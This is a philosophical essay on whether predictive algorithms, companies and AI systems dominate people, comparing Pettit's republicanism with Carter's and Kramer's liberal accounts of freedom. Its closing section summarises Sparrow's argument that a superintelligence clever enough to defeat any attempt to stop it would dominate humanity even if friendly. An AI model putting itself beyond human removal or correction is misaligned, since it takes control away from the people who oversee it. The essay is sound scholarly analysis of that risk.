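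Frankfurt used the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. Yet Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed, since Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

In a note, Frankfurt suggests how Black might know what Jones will choose. Jones has faced the same two options many times, and his face has always twitched just before he chose one of them and never before he chose the other. In machine learning terms, Black's method is a small forecasting system with one feature, the twitch. So far it has a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms.

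Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, not domination, so the case can only illustrate the republican argument. It does so well, because Jones can be fully responsible for his action, which depends on why he acted, and still be unfree in the republican sense, because Black could have stopped him.

Frankfurt notes that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take Black's place, as could natural forces with no will or design behind them. Jones would be no less responsible. But Pettit would no longer call Jones dominated if only natural forces limited his options, because domination requires an agent with control over the choice. The machine is harder to classify, since somebody programmed it.

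Black also differs from the employer because he follows one man and makes no mistakes, whereas the employer with the weaker forecast gets 500 people wrong and still nearly empties the hall. He differs from the ride-hailing company because he has already decided to step in if he needs to, while the company says it has no wish to use its forecast. Black would be more like the company if he could read the twitch and had the potion in his pocket but didn't care what Jones did. On the republican view, Jones would still depend on him, because Black might start to care.

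### Power that nobody notices

Jones may never learn about Black, and the 9,050 employees may never learn about the forecast, but for Pettit their ignorance makes no difference to their freedom. Someone who later finds out that another person could have interfered in their basic liberties will recognise that they were not fully free at the time, however free they felt.

The powerful party, on the other hand, must know what it can do. Pettit argues that someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not really able to interfere. For example, a ride-hailing company may collect battery readings for years without noticing that they reveal who will tolerate a high fare. During that time it can raise fares, but it can't deliberately single out riders who are anxious to get home. It gains that power when an analyst spots the pattern. From then on its riders depend on it in a new way, although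 they could not have seen anything change.

Pettit contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which is standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny thinks subordination is the more serious complaint. But on Pettit's reading, it exists only when the people involved are aware of the difference in power, and a stronger party could presumably end it by refusing to use or endorse that power. Such a refusal would not end domination, because a company that promises never to use a forecast may put its riders at ease but can still change its mind. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another, so his complaint doesn't apply to a company's power over a rider, whereas Pettit allows that a collective agent can dominate.

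### Adverts, prices and recommendations

The employer in the example removes an option outright. Many commercial uses of forecasts are less drastic and involve no lies, so it is not obvious that they interfere with anyone. Pettit's three kinds of interference (removing an option, replacing it with a worse one and misrepresenting it) help to distinguish the uses that interfere from those that don't.

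Suppose a platform shows an advert for a warehouse manager only to the people it predicts will apply. A nurse who wants to change career never sees it. Pettit says removing an option can involve something like agenda-setting. That seems to fit this case, but whether it does depends on how else the nurse might have heard about the job. If the vacancy is also on the employer's website, the nurse still has the option of applying and only lacks information. The platform hasn't misrepresented the job either, unless it led the nurse to believe they were seeing every vacancy.

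The case changes if nearly all employers in the area advertise through this one platform. Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's view that whoever controls the resources a person needs for an option has uncontrolled power over that choice. Knowing which jobs exist can be such a resource. The platform then has power over everyone looking for work, including those who see the advert, because the platform decides whether they see it. Gräf (2017), in *When Automated Profiling Threatens Our Freedom*, makes a similar complaint about the dating app Tinder, which studies users' behaviour to choose which singles they see and gives them little chance of finding out how it chooses.

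A personalized surcharge counts as replacement if the rider could already rely on the usual fare. People disagree about whether ride-hailing companies base fares on predictions about individual riders, but simple arithmetic shows why a company might be tempted to.

Suppose 1,000 late-night riders will all pay the usual fare of €15. Of these, 200 would pay €30 if they had to, and the other 800 would refuse. The company spends €10 on each ride and chooses between three policies.

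- If it charges everyone €15, it earns €5 on each of 1,000 rides, or €5,000.
- If it charges everyone €30, it earns €20 on each of 200 rides, or €4,000.
- If it charges €30 only to riders flagged by a forecast with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, it flags 250 people. Of these, 150 pay up, which brings in €3,000, and 100 refuse. The 750 unflagged riders bring in €3,750 at the usual fare, so the total is €6,750.

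Without the forecast, even a company that cared only about money would leave the fare at €15. The 800 riders who would refuse to pay double protect the 200 who would accept, because the company can't tell them apart. Once it can, riders have only whatever protection the law, competitors or the company's own restraint provide. If the company doubled the fare for the 250 riders the forecast flags, 150 would pay an extra €15 each and the other 100 would lose a ride they would have bought at the usual fare. If it doesn't use the forecast, all 1,000 still ride for €15, but the 250 flagged riders do so because of its goodwill.

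How serious this is depends on the size of the surcharge and on the rider. Pettit thinks people may not need protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. One surcharge after a party may well be trivial, but a hospital cleaner who finishes after the last bus five nights a week could pay an extra €75 a week and might have to give up the job.

Recommendations usually fall outside all three categories. A film service that suggests a thriller leaves the rest of its catalogue available, so the suggestion only adds an option, like a reward that people can turn down. But Pettit thinks that an offer people cannot refuse reduces their freedom just as a penalty does, even if they welcome it. An insurer that offers a discount to customers who wear a fitness tracker adds an option. If it later insures only customers who wear one, it removes the option of being insured without a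 tracker.

Gräf goes further and finds domination whenever a company personalizes someone's environment without giving them control over how. On that test, a feed of suggestions that users can scroll past but can't adjust would dominate them. On Pettit's account, the feed could dominate them only if it also made other things harder to find, for instance because the service has no search function. Otherwise, users lose nothing by ignoring the suggestions, and the company can't easily change that.

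### When prediction amounts to domination

These cases suggest that domination requires four conditions at once: the party with the prediction can act on it, the choice matters, the person concerned has no control over how that party acts, and that person would lose a lot by leaving the relationship.

The requirement that a predictor be able to act on its predictions excludes many good forecasters, such as a pollster who knows how a district will vote but can't close its polling stations. It doesn't exclude a company that would need a day's work to turn its data into a forecast, because a power that takes a day to use is still considerable.

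For Pettit, the choices that matter are the basic liberties, which people need in order to flourish in their society. He thinks dominating any choice may be bad as far as it goes, but it becomes clearly objectionable when the choice is a basic liberty, because then the person is dominated. A streaming service that could hide a film from one viewer has a little uncontrolled power. The employer's power over the union meeting is much more serious because it affects the freedom to associate.

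The lack of control is the centre of the case that the philosopher Jonne Maas makes against AI in public life. Much writing about digital domination concerns online platforms. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, looks instead at AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, which help to decide who receives goods such as medical treatment and social benefits. The argument has three parts:

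1. People need fair access to these sectors in order to exercise their basic liberties. Somebody who is wrongly refused treatment, for example, may become unable to find work.
2. The sectors increasingly rely on AI systems that the people subject to them cannot hold to account, because regulation is ineffective.
3. These people therefore live under uncontrolled power over their basic liberties.

Maas concludes that all citizens of modern digital societies are dominated, since everybody needs the basic liberties. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), traces this domination to the decision-making power of developers and the organisations that deploy their systems, the opacity of the technology, and social structures that make decisions hard to challenge.

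People need what Maas calls "participation teeth", legal means to force their input into decisions about a system's design. Inviting the public to help design a system is not enough if the developers may ignore what they hear. Explaining the systems better would not be enough either. Maas compares an AI system that comes with explanations to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. The subjects are better informed, but they can't make him serve their interests.

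The dictator comparison is convincing and shows why a company's openness about its forecasts would not by itself free anyone from domination. The claim that every citizen is dominated needs more support, because courts, regulators and appeals work better in some countries and sectors than in others. A patient whose doctor can overrule the software and who can complain to a tribunal is in a much better position than a claimant whose benefits stop automatically, with no one to call. Maas also says the opacity of AI makes explanation impossible, and treats explanation as a condition of accountability. But an official can reverse a decision without knowing how a model reached its score, so some control is possible even over an opaque system.

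Opacity creates a difficulty specific to learned predictions. Hans de Zwart, in *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, contrasts systems that apply explicit rules with systems that learn from examples. If a benefits office refuses anyone who earns more than a fixed amount, applicants can know the rule, show that it was misapplied or campaign against it. If it refuses people because they resemble past claimants who committed fraud, applicants have no shared reason to dispute, and de Zwart thinks meaningful contestation becomes practically impossible. De Zwart concludes that public bodies should prefer rules, especially for high-stakes decisions, but cautions that rule-based systems may also fall short of democratic standards. If nobody could challenge a rule, people would know what they wanted to challenge but would be just as dependent on the office.

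A kinder institution could still dominate people through its power to act on predictions. Tafani (2024), in *Do AI systems have politics*, criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring only a risk assessment of systems that make decisions based on predictions about individuals. She likens this to asking whether a despot is benevolent, when his subjects have lost their freedom either way, and would ban the systems. The comparison fits when the institution writes its own assessment, but less well when the people concerned can enforce the result in court, because they can then overrule the institution.

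People can escape much uncontrolled power by walking away. Aytac argues that users of the largest social media platforms can't do this without losing too much. A person who leaves can still write to a newspaper or speak at a local meeting, but the audience stays on the platform. Because political movements and politicians now depend on visibility online, leaving would make it harder for people to use their political rights effectively. Aytac therefore gives little weight to users' agreement to the terms of service.

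On this basis Aytac finds that platforms have two kinds of power over citizens, content moderation and ranking. In moderating content, the platforms decide what counts as hate speech, for instance, and can suspend an account at their discretion. Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of the Black Lives Matter movement. For Aytac this power is domination even if the platforms decide such cases well, just as for Pettit a kind master still dominates. Ranking is closer to the problem of prediction, because it relies on guesses about what each user will respond to. The algorithms favour posts that provoke a reaction, which, Aytac argues, makes patient debate more tiring and time-consuming. An algorithm that pushed everyone towards civility would also count as domination in Aytac's view, because it would make it harder to confront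 opponents or rally allies.

Aytac calls this "quasi-public" domination. Private companies hold the power, but it affects people as citizens and can weaken the public criticism that is supposed to keep governments in check.

Aytac argues that social media companies can dominate ordinary people even though social media gave them far more ways to speak. Aytac compares this to a loan, which expands a person's options but puts the borrower under the lender's power if the lender can use the debt to interfere in what the borrower does. The same reasoning applies to ride-hailing, which gave people new ways to get home at midnight but also gave companies new power over them. Aytac also discounts Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent panel that can reverse the company's decisions on content, because it exists at the goodwill of corporate executives.

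The argument about ranking is weaker than the one about moderation. Research on whether algorithms trap people among the like-minded is mixed, as Aytac concedes, and if only some users are affected, the interference is limited to them. Pettit's definition also requires the interfering party to act knowingly, and a company may not know that its ranking makes debate harder. But neither problem affects the version of the argument that rests on a company's unused power to interfere. A company that could decide tomorrow to rank posts about a strike lower controls how many people see them, even if its present ranking does no harm.

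The cases so far meet the four conditions to different degrees. The union employer meets all of them: it can act, the choice is a basic liberty, the staff have no say and leaving means giving up their income. The film service that suggests a thriller meets almost none. The rider's case falls in between. The company can act and the rider can't check it, but on most afternoons the rider could open a rival app or take a bus and lose little. At midnight with 4% battery, leaving may mean a long walk in the dark, so the company has a hold over the rider until the rider reaches a charger. The cleaner who needs a ride every night is in the same position more permanently.

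### Whether the forecast has to be accurate

Accuracy is not one of the four conditions, and accurate prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for domination. Friends and pollsters can make very accurate predictions about people without dominating them, while a slaveholder who never tries to predict what a slave will do still dominates that slave.

An employer may even act on a worthless forecast that it believes is good. It would move as many as 1,000 people on the evening of the meeting, about one in twenty of whom had meant to attend, and all 10,000 would still depend on the employer's will. In one respect they would be worse off than under a good forecast, because more of them would lose their evening for no reason. Inaccuracy is a strong objection to using a system, but it does not show that the people subject to it are free.

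Accuracy matters because it changes what someone can do with a given amount of power, and the accuracy needed is often low. In the fare example, the company gains €15 from every flagged rider who accepts the doubled fare and loses €5 on every one who refuses. Charging double is profitable if more than one in four flagged riders accepts (a precision above 25%). Flagging riders at random would give a precision of 20%, so a forecast only slightly better than chance would be enough.

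The employer has a fixed budget, so false alarms limit it in a different way. With a hit rate of 95%, the number of flagged people exceeds 1,000 once the false-alarm rate passes about 5.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the forecast flags 475 people who would attend and 950 who would not, so it is wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people it flags. The employer can move only 1,000 of these 1,425 people. If it picks them at random from the list, it still keeps about 333 of the 500 who would attend away from the meeting, compared with about 50 if it had no forecast.

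## The view that unused power does not reduce freedom

On Pettit's account, the employer that forecasts who will attend a union meeting makes its whole staff unfree in that choice, including workers whose shifts it never changes. Two liberal philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, would disagree. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter 2013) and *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer 2010), they accept that people can lose freedom before anyone interferes with them, but hold that power reduces freedom only in proportion to the probability that its holder will use it. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) explains that he and Kramer dispute the republican definition of freedom, not the policies that republicans recommend.

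### Counting combinations of actions

Carter defines unfreedom narrowly. Other people make someone unfree to do something only by making it impossible. A neighbour's three-metre wall that you cannot climb makes you unfree to enter the garden, but a two-metre wall that you could climb with great effort does not. On this definition, you also remain free to walk through an open gate even if the neighbour credibly threatens to kill you for it. Carter defends this by comparing threats with offers, since both work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a space will usually influence a driver more than the threat of a $10 fine, yet hardly anyone thinks a generous offer takes away the freedom to park.

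Threats still matter, because they limit what a person can do in combination. Someone who meets a highwayman can keep the money or stay alive, but not both. For Carter and Kramer, a person's overall freedom depends on which sets of actions they can perform together, and on how likely other people are to stop them if they try. Carter calls the total risk a person's expected preclusion:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

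There are n combinations of actions, and each p is the probability that somebody would make a given combination impossible if the person attempted it. A higher total means the person is less free.

Suppose a worker could attend a union meeting, keep the job, or do both, and the three possibilities count equally. If the employer is 90% likely to sack anyone who attends, the worker can still do either one but probably not both, so E, the expected number of possibilities lost, is 0.9. If the employer instead forecasts who will attend and has a 95% chance of preventing this worker from going by assigning the late shift, both possibilities that include the meeting are threatened, and E rises to 1.9. If the employer could use either method but certainly won't, E is zero.

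Accuracy therefore matters more directly in this theory than in Pettit's. On Carter's measure, a worker who wants to attend loses more freedom as the forecast's hit rate rises. Kramer adds that stopping someone at the last moment usually requires monitoring and rapid intervention, which are often unrealistic, so early warning matters on the liberal view too.

The freedom of staff who have no interest in the union is harder to judge, because it depends on what would happen if they tried to go. If their change of mind showed up in the data, for example because they began eating lunch with the organisers, the employer would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If they decided on the day and left no trace, the employer would have only a 5% chance of flagging them, which is its false-alarm rate. On this view, a person whose changes of mind are hard to predict keeps more freedom than a more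 predictable colleague.

### Three predictors

How far the two theories disagree depends on the predictor. Imagine three, each able to forecast whether you are about to do X.

| Predictor | Carter and Kramer | Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper would stop you if it forecast X | Less free, in proportion to its chance of success | Unfree |
| The abstainer could stop you but never would | Free | Unfree, if nothing checks the abstainer |
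| The onlooker has no means of stopping you | Free | Free |

On Carter's and Kramer's theories, the gatekeeper already reduces a person's freedom, even if that person never wants to do X. Carter holds that people are unfree to do something if somebody would make it impossible were they to try. Kramer's definition of unfreedom likewise covers a mere disposition to prevent an action, whether or not the person attempts it. Frankfurt's Black therefore makes Jones unfree on both theories, because he would step in if a twitch in Jones's face showed that Jones was about to make a choice Black opposed.

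Carter holds that a secret gatekeeper restricts people as much as one that announces itself, because a warning is only evidence of what the gatekeeper would do. An employer that falsely claims it can forecast attendance may frighten staff into staying at home, but on this view it has not reduced what they could do. Pettit would probably still call the claim interference, because it misrepresents their options.

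An onlooker with no power of its own can still reduce people's freedom if it can pass its forecasts to someone who can act on them. In Carter's account of indirect restrictions, your doing X would lead one party to act, and that action would lead other people to stop you from doing something else. For example, an analyst with no power over anyone would restrict workers' freedom by publishing a list of likely union members if employers would use it to refuse them jobs. If the analyst might gain power later, Carter would count that danger against the workers' freedom now, according to how probable it is, while Pettit would say that the workers might come to be dominated but are not dominated yet.

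The dispute is therefore about those who have power but are certain never to use it. A ride-hailing company that can tell who will accept a doubled fare, and says it will never use the knowledge, in effect claims to be in this position. But few companies are certain to abstain forever. In the invented fare example, charging flagged riders double was the most profitable policy. If there were a 5% chance each year that the company would start doing this, the chance that it would do so within ten years would be about 40%. On Carter's theory, its riders would already have lost some freedom.

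How much riders stand to lose depends on how much money they have. Carter argues that a person without the fare is unfree to board a plane, because staff would stop them, and that money buys freedom by removing such obstacles. A rider with €100 who pays €30 instead of €15 still gets home but has €15 less to spend on other things, while a rider with only €20 can't pay the €30 fare and so can't get home.

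### The gentle giant

*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) retells Kramer's best-known argument against the republicans. A giant of superior strength and intelligence could bend everyone in her village to her will. She hates the idea of interfering with her neighbours, so she retires to some far hills to avoid them. The chance that she will ever restrain anybody is effectively zero. A theory on which the mere possession of power takes away freedom seems to imply that she makes the villagers unfree, which Kramer thinks is plainly wrong. Kramer notes that such a recluse might instead have the same power through lineage or talent, if many people would eagerly follow them.

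On the liberal view, a forecast affects your freedom by changing the probability that a powerful party will stop you. That probability is the chance that the party will want to stop you, multiplied by the chance that it will succeed if it does. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an employer will turn against the union. A forecast that raises the employer's chance of stopping a given attender from 10% to 95% raises the overall risk from 0.2% to 1.9%. There is no chance that the giant in the story will want to interfere, so even a perfect forecast of everything the villagers do would leave them as free as before. In ordinary cases the two chances may not be independent, since an employer that can quietly pick out a few hundred people has more reason to try than one that would have to move thousands.

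Another example that favours the liberals comes from the political theorist Ian Shapiro, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everybody knows that he only beats up black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. The encyclopedia notes that the example is less damaging to republicans if domination is not the only political evil, because they can then say that the black children suffer a further wrong. That reply seems right, but republicans who give it concede that unused power can't be all that matters.

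The probability view has awkward cases too. Boccacci considers a slave who would be destitute if released, and whose kindly owner provides plenty of resources and rarely asks for anything. Poverty would expose the freed slave to constant interference, so the liberal measure can imply that this person was freer as a slave. Boccacci also quotes an example from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, in which Tania stands in front of the only lift to Sue's flat, in a country where no law restrains her, but gives way whenever Sue approaches. On the liberal measure, Sue is just as free as she would be if Tania did not exist.

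Boccacci's solution is to keep the liberal measure of how much freedom people have and to add that domination makes their freedom less valuable. Carter thinks freedom is valuable as such partly because people don't know what they will want in future, which gives them a reason to keep options open. A company that could reliably predict a customer's wants might therefore argue that the customer loses nothing if it removes all the other options. But Carter defines freedom by what people can do, whatever they want, so the customer would be less free even if they never noticed.

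### Dependence, self-censorship and ingratiation

The historian Quentin Skinner, who with Pettit did much to revive the republican theory, replies that Carter and Kramer overlook what dependence does to people. Kramer quotes his claim that under rulers with discretionary powers, civil liberty always depends "on their goodwill". In *Republicanism and Political Theory*, a review of a book in which the two sides debated, Oberdiek (2008) reports Skinner's argument that Carter and Kramer confuse the existence of slavery with the predicament of slaves who begin to reflect on their servitude. Skinner argues that people who realise they are at someone's mercy watch what they say and learn to grovel.

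Kramer and Carter can account for much of this. On their view, a slave who grovels has lost the combination of speaking frankly and escaping punishment. Pettit would say instead that the threat of a beating has replaced the option of speaking frankly with a worse one. Both descriptions explain why a worker who avoids the organisers' lunch table has lost something, but neither shows that unused power reduces freedom when nobody knows about it.

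Ingratiation is a harder case for the liberals. Someone who merely stays quiet to please a powerful person gains no freedom on Carter's measure, which depends on what would happen if they spoke. But if a worker befriends the manager, and the manager would now let this worker attend any union meeting, the probability of interference has fallen, and Carter has to say that the worker has become freer. Republicans extend Berlin's point that prisoners can't free themselves by learning to like prison, and argue that they can't do it by charming the warden either. Carter could correctly answer that a prisoner whom the warden would let out can do more than one whom the warden would not. Republicans reply that the prisoner could still leave only with the warden's permission.

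Pettit now describes the disagreement in terms of two causes for concern. One is the probability that somebody will interfere, which varies with their mood and circumstances. The other is their power to interfere, which remains however unlikely they are to use it. He accepts that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely. The main question is whether the concern about power is a concern about freedom or about something else, such as status or security, and examples alone are unlikely to settle it.

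Unused forecasts still give a practical reason to examine a company's power. Applying Carter's theory requires estimating how likely the company is to start using its forecasts, which outsiders can rarely do well. Applying Pettit's requires knowing what the company could do with them and what would stop it. A regulator can find that out more easily, though this doesn't prove that Pettit is right about what freedom is.

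### Is domination everywhere?

If an unchecked capacity to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, then a muscular neighbour dominates others, as does a smooth talker who could part the gullible from their savings or a stranger who could take the last seat in a café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination", because a complaint that applies to all of social life is hardly worth making. Kramer raises it against the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who holds that freedom must not depend on anyone else's will. Kramer argues that officials acting together could remove any of a citizen's options, by killing them if necessary, so on Simmonds's theory nobody in a law-governed society would be free. Carter and a co-author argue in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (2019) that if even improbable constraints count, unfreedom is everywhere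 and freedom is impossible.

Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what might happen. Strangers might one day band together against you, but they don't have that power over you until they form a group that can act and know that they can. This answers the objection about imaginary gangs, but not the objections about the gentle giant or about companies that know what they can do.

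A music service might predict which song each listener will play next and be able to hide any song from any listener. Pettit can say that the choice of song is not a basic liberty and that the penalty is trivial. Other writers have tried different ways of deciding which powers count as domination.

The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. She is concerned about care relationships, in which a parent or nurse could easily harm the person who depends on them. Oberdiek reports her view that a theory that condemns unused capacities to interfere condemns too many legitimate relationships. On her test, the music service dominates nobody until it hides a song or tries to. But the union employer would also dominate nobody on the day before it changed the shifts. The philosopher M. Victoria Costa objects that such a view would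 not count women as dominated if they escape interference through seduction, ingratiation or avoidance. Her objection also applies to the workers who change lunch tables.

Christopher McCammon, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, looks instead for power suited to coercion. Such "impositional" power lets one party replace another's will with its own by making refusal worse for the other than compliance. An employer usually has this power, but the music service lacks it, since a listener who ignores its suggestions loses nothing. A ride-hailing company has a little of it over a stranded rider and almost none over anyone else.

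McCammon's test may miss some serious cases of domination. Orlando Lazar, one of his critics, uses the term micro-domination for powers that seem trivial individually but are serious in combination. Imagine that shops, delivery apps and ticket sellers predict what a customer will put up with, and between them add 40 cents to each of five purchases a day. No single surcharge would make anyone defer to a shop, but together they cost €730 a year. The same customer may also wait longer on the telephone and see fewer delivery slots because a model predicts that they won't complain. Lazar's idea implies that we should consider how many small choices a predictor can affect, and for how long. It applies most clearly when one company has all these powers. If fifty companies each have one, no single company controls much of the customer's life, and it is harder to know whom to complain to.

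Frank Lovett, another republican, asks whether people can safely ignore a power when they decide what to do. In the encyclopedia's example, the students in an ordinary class could physically drive their professor out of the room. But it would be irrational for any of them to start without a shared understanding that others would join in, so the professor need not take the possibility seriously. Similarly, laws against abuse don't make it impossible for carers to abuse patients, but the penalties are serious enough to help patients disregard the danger.

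A listener can ignore the music service's power because nothing important depends on it, but staff can't ignore the union employer's. On Lovett's view, a promise not to use that power would not change this, because self-restraint by the powerful does not reduce domination. Carter would give weight to a reliable promise because it makes interference less likely. Asking whether people can ignore a power needs care when a forecast is secret, since people who ignore a power only because they have never heard of it are not safe from it.

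Lovett's test seems the most useful of the four for predictions, because it excludes trivial cases and can be applied before any harm occurs. But a power is often safe to ignore because its use is very unlikely, so his position is close to the liberal one wherever sanctions make interference rare.

### Kolodny's complaint about inferiority

Niko Kolodny thinks both sides have misdescribed what is wrong with being at someone's mercy. In his 2023 book, as Pettit reports, he argues that slaves and members of low castes object to ranking below other people. He thinks republicans focus on mere possibility, as if the complaint were that the powerful person treats you badly in some imaginary world. In his view, people have a claim against being inferior in the actual world.

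For Kolodny, someone can rank below another person because that person has power over them, has more power over third parties, or receives more regard without deserving it. Such inequalities are objectionable only when nothing tempers them. They matter less if they are brief, limited to a few contexts or easy to escape, or if the parties are equals in some deeper way. On this account, an employee whose manager can predict and thwart every plan has a much stronger complaint than a rider who can switch apps tomorrow.

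Pettit replies that power over someone is a fact about the actual world even when it goes unused. He also rejects Kolodny's claim that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to rank. He thinks they refer to power, and that low rank follows once the power becomes public. His most telling example is Torvald and Nora, the couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Nora's only problem were inferiority, it would end once Torvald was full of goodwill and regretted the power the law gave him, but republicans would still want to change the law. Pettit adds that Kolodny's theory oddly implies that the weak could end their own subordination by becoming defiant, and would have themselves to blame if they didn't.

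These points are strong objections to the claim that inferiority can replace domination, but they don't show that inferiority is unimportant, and the two complaints often arise together. Because subordination depends on what people are aware of, Kolodny's theory also explains little about secret forecasts. It is more useful when people know their scores and others treat them accordingly, as when a firm sends its "low-value" customers to the back of the queue.

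The theories differ most clearly over a predictor that treats everyone alike. Suppose the ride-hailing company still forecasts what each rider would pay, but uses the forecasts only to set one fare for all, including its own managers. Kolodny would see little left to object to, since no rider ranks below another. Some of his conditions for state officials also fit the managers, who should use their power for impersonal reasons and be subject to their own decisions.

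Pettit distinguishes a state's discriminatory power, which lets it pick on particular people, from its discretionary power, which lets it impose any uniform rule regardless of what citizens think. He would say that the company has lost the first kind of power and kept the second. It can no longer single out the rider with 4% battery, but it may still be able to double the fare for everybody. Whether that dominates anyone depends on how much they need the ride and what limits the company. For Carter, uniformity in itself makes no difference to freedom. He imagines the Australian government fencing off the whole outback. A resident of Milan would then be unfree to enter it, even if they had no plans to visit and nobody had them in mind.

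A bank that refuses every applicant with a risk score above 15% also treats everyone alike, in that it applies one rule to all. But its rule may not meet Pettit's conditions for the rule of law, which he wrote for states. People must be able to know the rules, understand them and use them to guide their lives. A baker can know the cut-off and still not know how to stay under it, because the score depends on how other bakers repaid their loans.

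## Whether the dominator is a company, an AI system or a social structure

A baker who is refused a loan knows which bank refused it, but many predictions pass through several organisations before they affect anyone. Suppose a renter applies for flats in a city. A data broker has sold records of late bill payments to a software company, which used them to train a model that predicts who will fall behind on rent. Forty letting agencies subscribe to the model and reject anyone who scores above the software's suggested cut-off. This renter scores above it, so all forty reject them. The broker's staff say they only sell data, the software company's staff say they only give advice, and the agencies' staff say they only follow the score.

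Most republicans hold that only an agent can dominate, meaning a person or a group organised well enough to act on shared aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frank Lovett's formula that "to be dominated is to have a master". The renter's case is awkward for this view because the renter can't find a home but seems to have no master.

John Steinbeck described the same frustration in *The Grapes of Wrath*, where a farmer facing eviction wants to know whom to shoot. The tractor driver takes orders from the bank and the bank takes orders from the East, so perhaps there is nobody. In *Nobody to shoot*, Lukes and Hayward (2012) disagree about whether power needs somebody behind it. For Steven Lukes, the powerful are those we can reasonably hold responsible for limits on other people's freedom. Clarissa Hayward thinks power also includes limits that no one in particular imposed,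 provided they are serious, unequal and possible to change. The answer affects the remedy, because suing one company will do little about a problem that the whole market produces.

### The company behind the model

Republican theorists usually hold that people use AI systems to dominate other people. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that some algorithms help sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. Aytac likewise treats social media companies as the dominators and their ranking software as the means.

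The best argument for this answer is that people who delegate a decision keep the power to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions factories where software has replaced human bosses. The software assigns workloads and cuts workers' hours or dismisses them if they miss its targets, and they usually can't contest what it does. But managers installed the software and could remove it. A slaveholder who settled every punishment by rolling dice would still be the master, because he could put the dice away. The managers may not know how the software reaches a score, but they know they can overrule it, which is the kind of knowledge Pettit's theory requires.

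The company can also be an agent in its own right, apart from the people who run it. List defends this idea in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, and has also written about it with Pettit. He argues that if our best explanations can't do without a property, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations have the same difficulty with states. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. On this view, riders can depend on a ride-hailing company's will even after everyone who designed its pricing has left.

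Companies sometimes cause harm that nobody inside them chose. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the loss. List calls this a responsibility gap and would close it by holding the company itself responsible.

The renter's case is harder because the power is spread across many companies. If one agency overruled the score, the other thirty-nine would still refuse the renter. The software company could raise the cut-off for all forty at once, so it has more power over the renter than any agency does, although it has never refused anyone a flat. If the agencies instead bought from ten companies whose models were trained on similar payment records, the renter's prospects would be just as bad, and no single company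 could improve them much.

Lovett allows that people without a formal organisation can dominate as a "latent team" if each can count on the others to join in. In the encyclopedia's example, a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, and the diners and staff are ready to remove him together. The letting agencies don't rely on one another, because each would refuse the renter whatever the others did. Republicans who think domination requires a master would have to say that the renter suffers an injustice but isn't dominated.

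### Whether an AI system could be the master

Some philosophers think that an AI system could itself dominate people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much research on AI safety tries to ensure that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, would be kind to us. Sparrow argues that kindness would not be enough:

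1. A being dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without having to answer to them.
2. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices, and would be clever enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. Good intentions affect how it would use this power, but don't take the power away.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate humanity.

Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would still dominate people if it consulted them and did what they asked, because legitimate power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to its citizens' reasons, and the citizens must be able to remove it if they are not convinced. Nobody could remove a superintelligence. We would also fail Pettit's eyeball test, because we would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them.

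Engineers might instead build an AI that never wants to harm us. Sparrow still considers this domination, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. In Sparrow's view, we would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that such a system would count as an agent, or that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most of us can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents.

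Luck's larger objection is that the argument applies equally well to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere at will, and people could not overthrow God either. Anyone who would like there to be a good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. This is a real difficulty, but a consistent republican could keep the premises and agree that life under even a perfect ruler is unfree. Carter and Kramer would avoid the problem, because they would treat an AI that was certain never to interfere like their gentle giant.

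Sparrow's argument concerns a machine that nobody can switch off, and the systems that score renters and riders are very different. List gives three conditions for being an agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

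The tenant-screening model meets at most the first condition. Its score represents how likely the renter is to miss payments, but it has no aim concerning the renter and only produces a number. Its developers had the goal of reducing its errors and adjusted it to do so. List thinks weaker systems of this kind may be best viewed as tools. Software that ranks posts comes closer to being an agent, because it selects what each user sees in order to raise some measure of engagement. If a ride-hailing company told a system to maximise revenue and let it study riders and set their fares without approval, that system would have a good claim to meet all three conditions.

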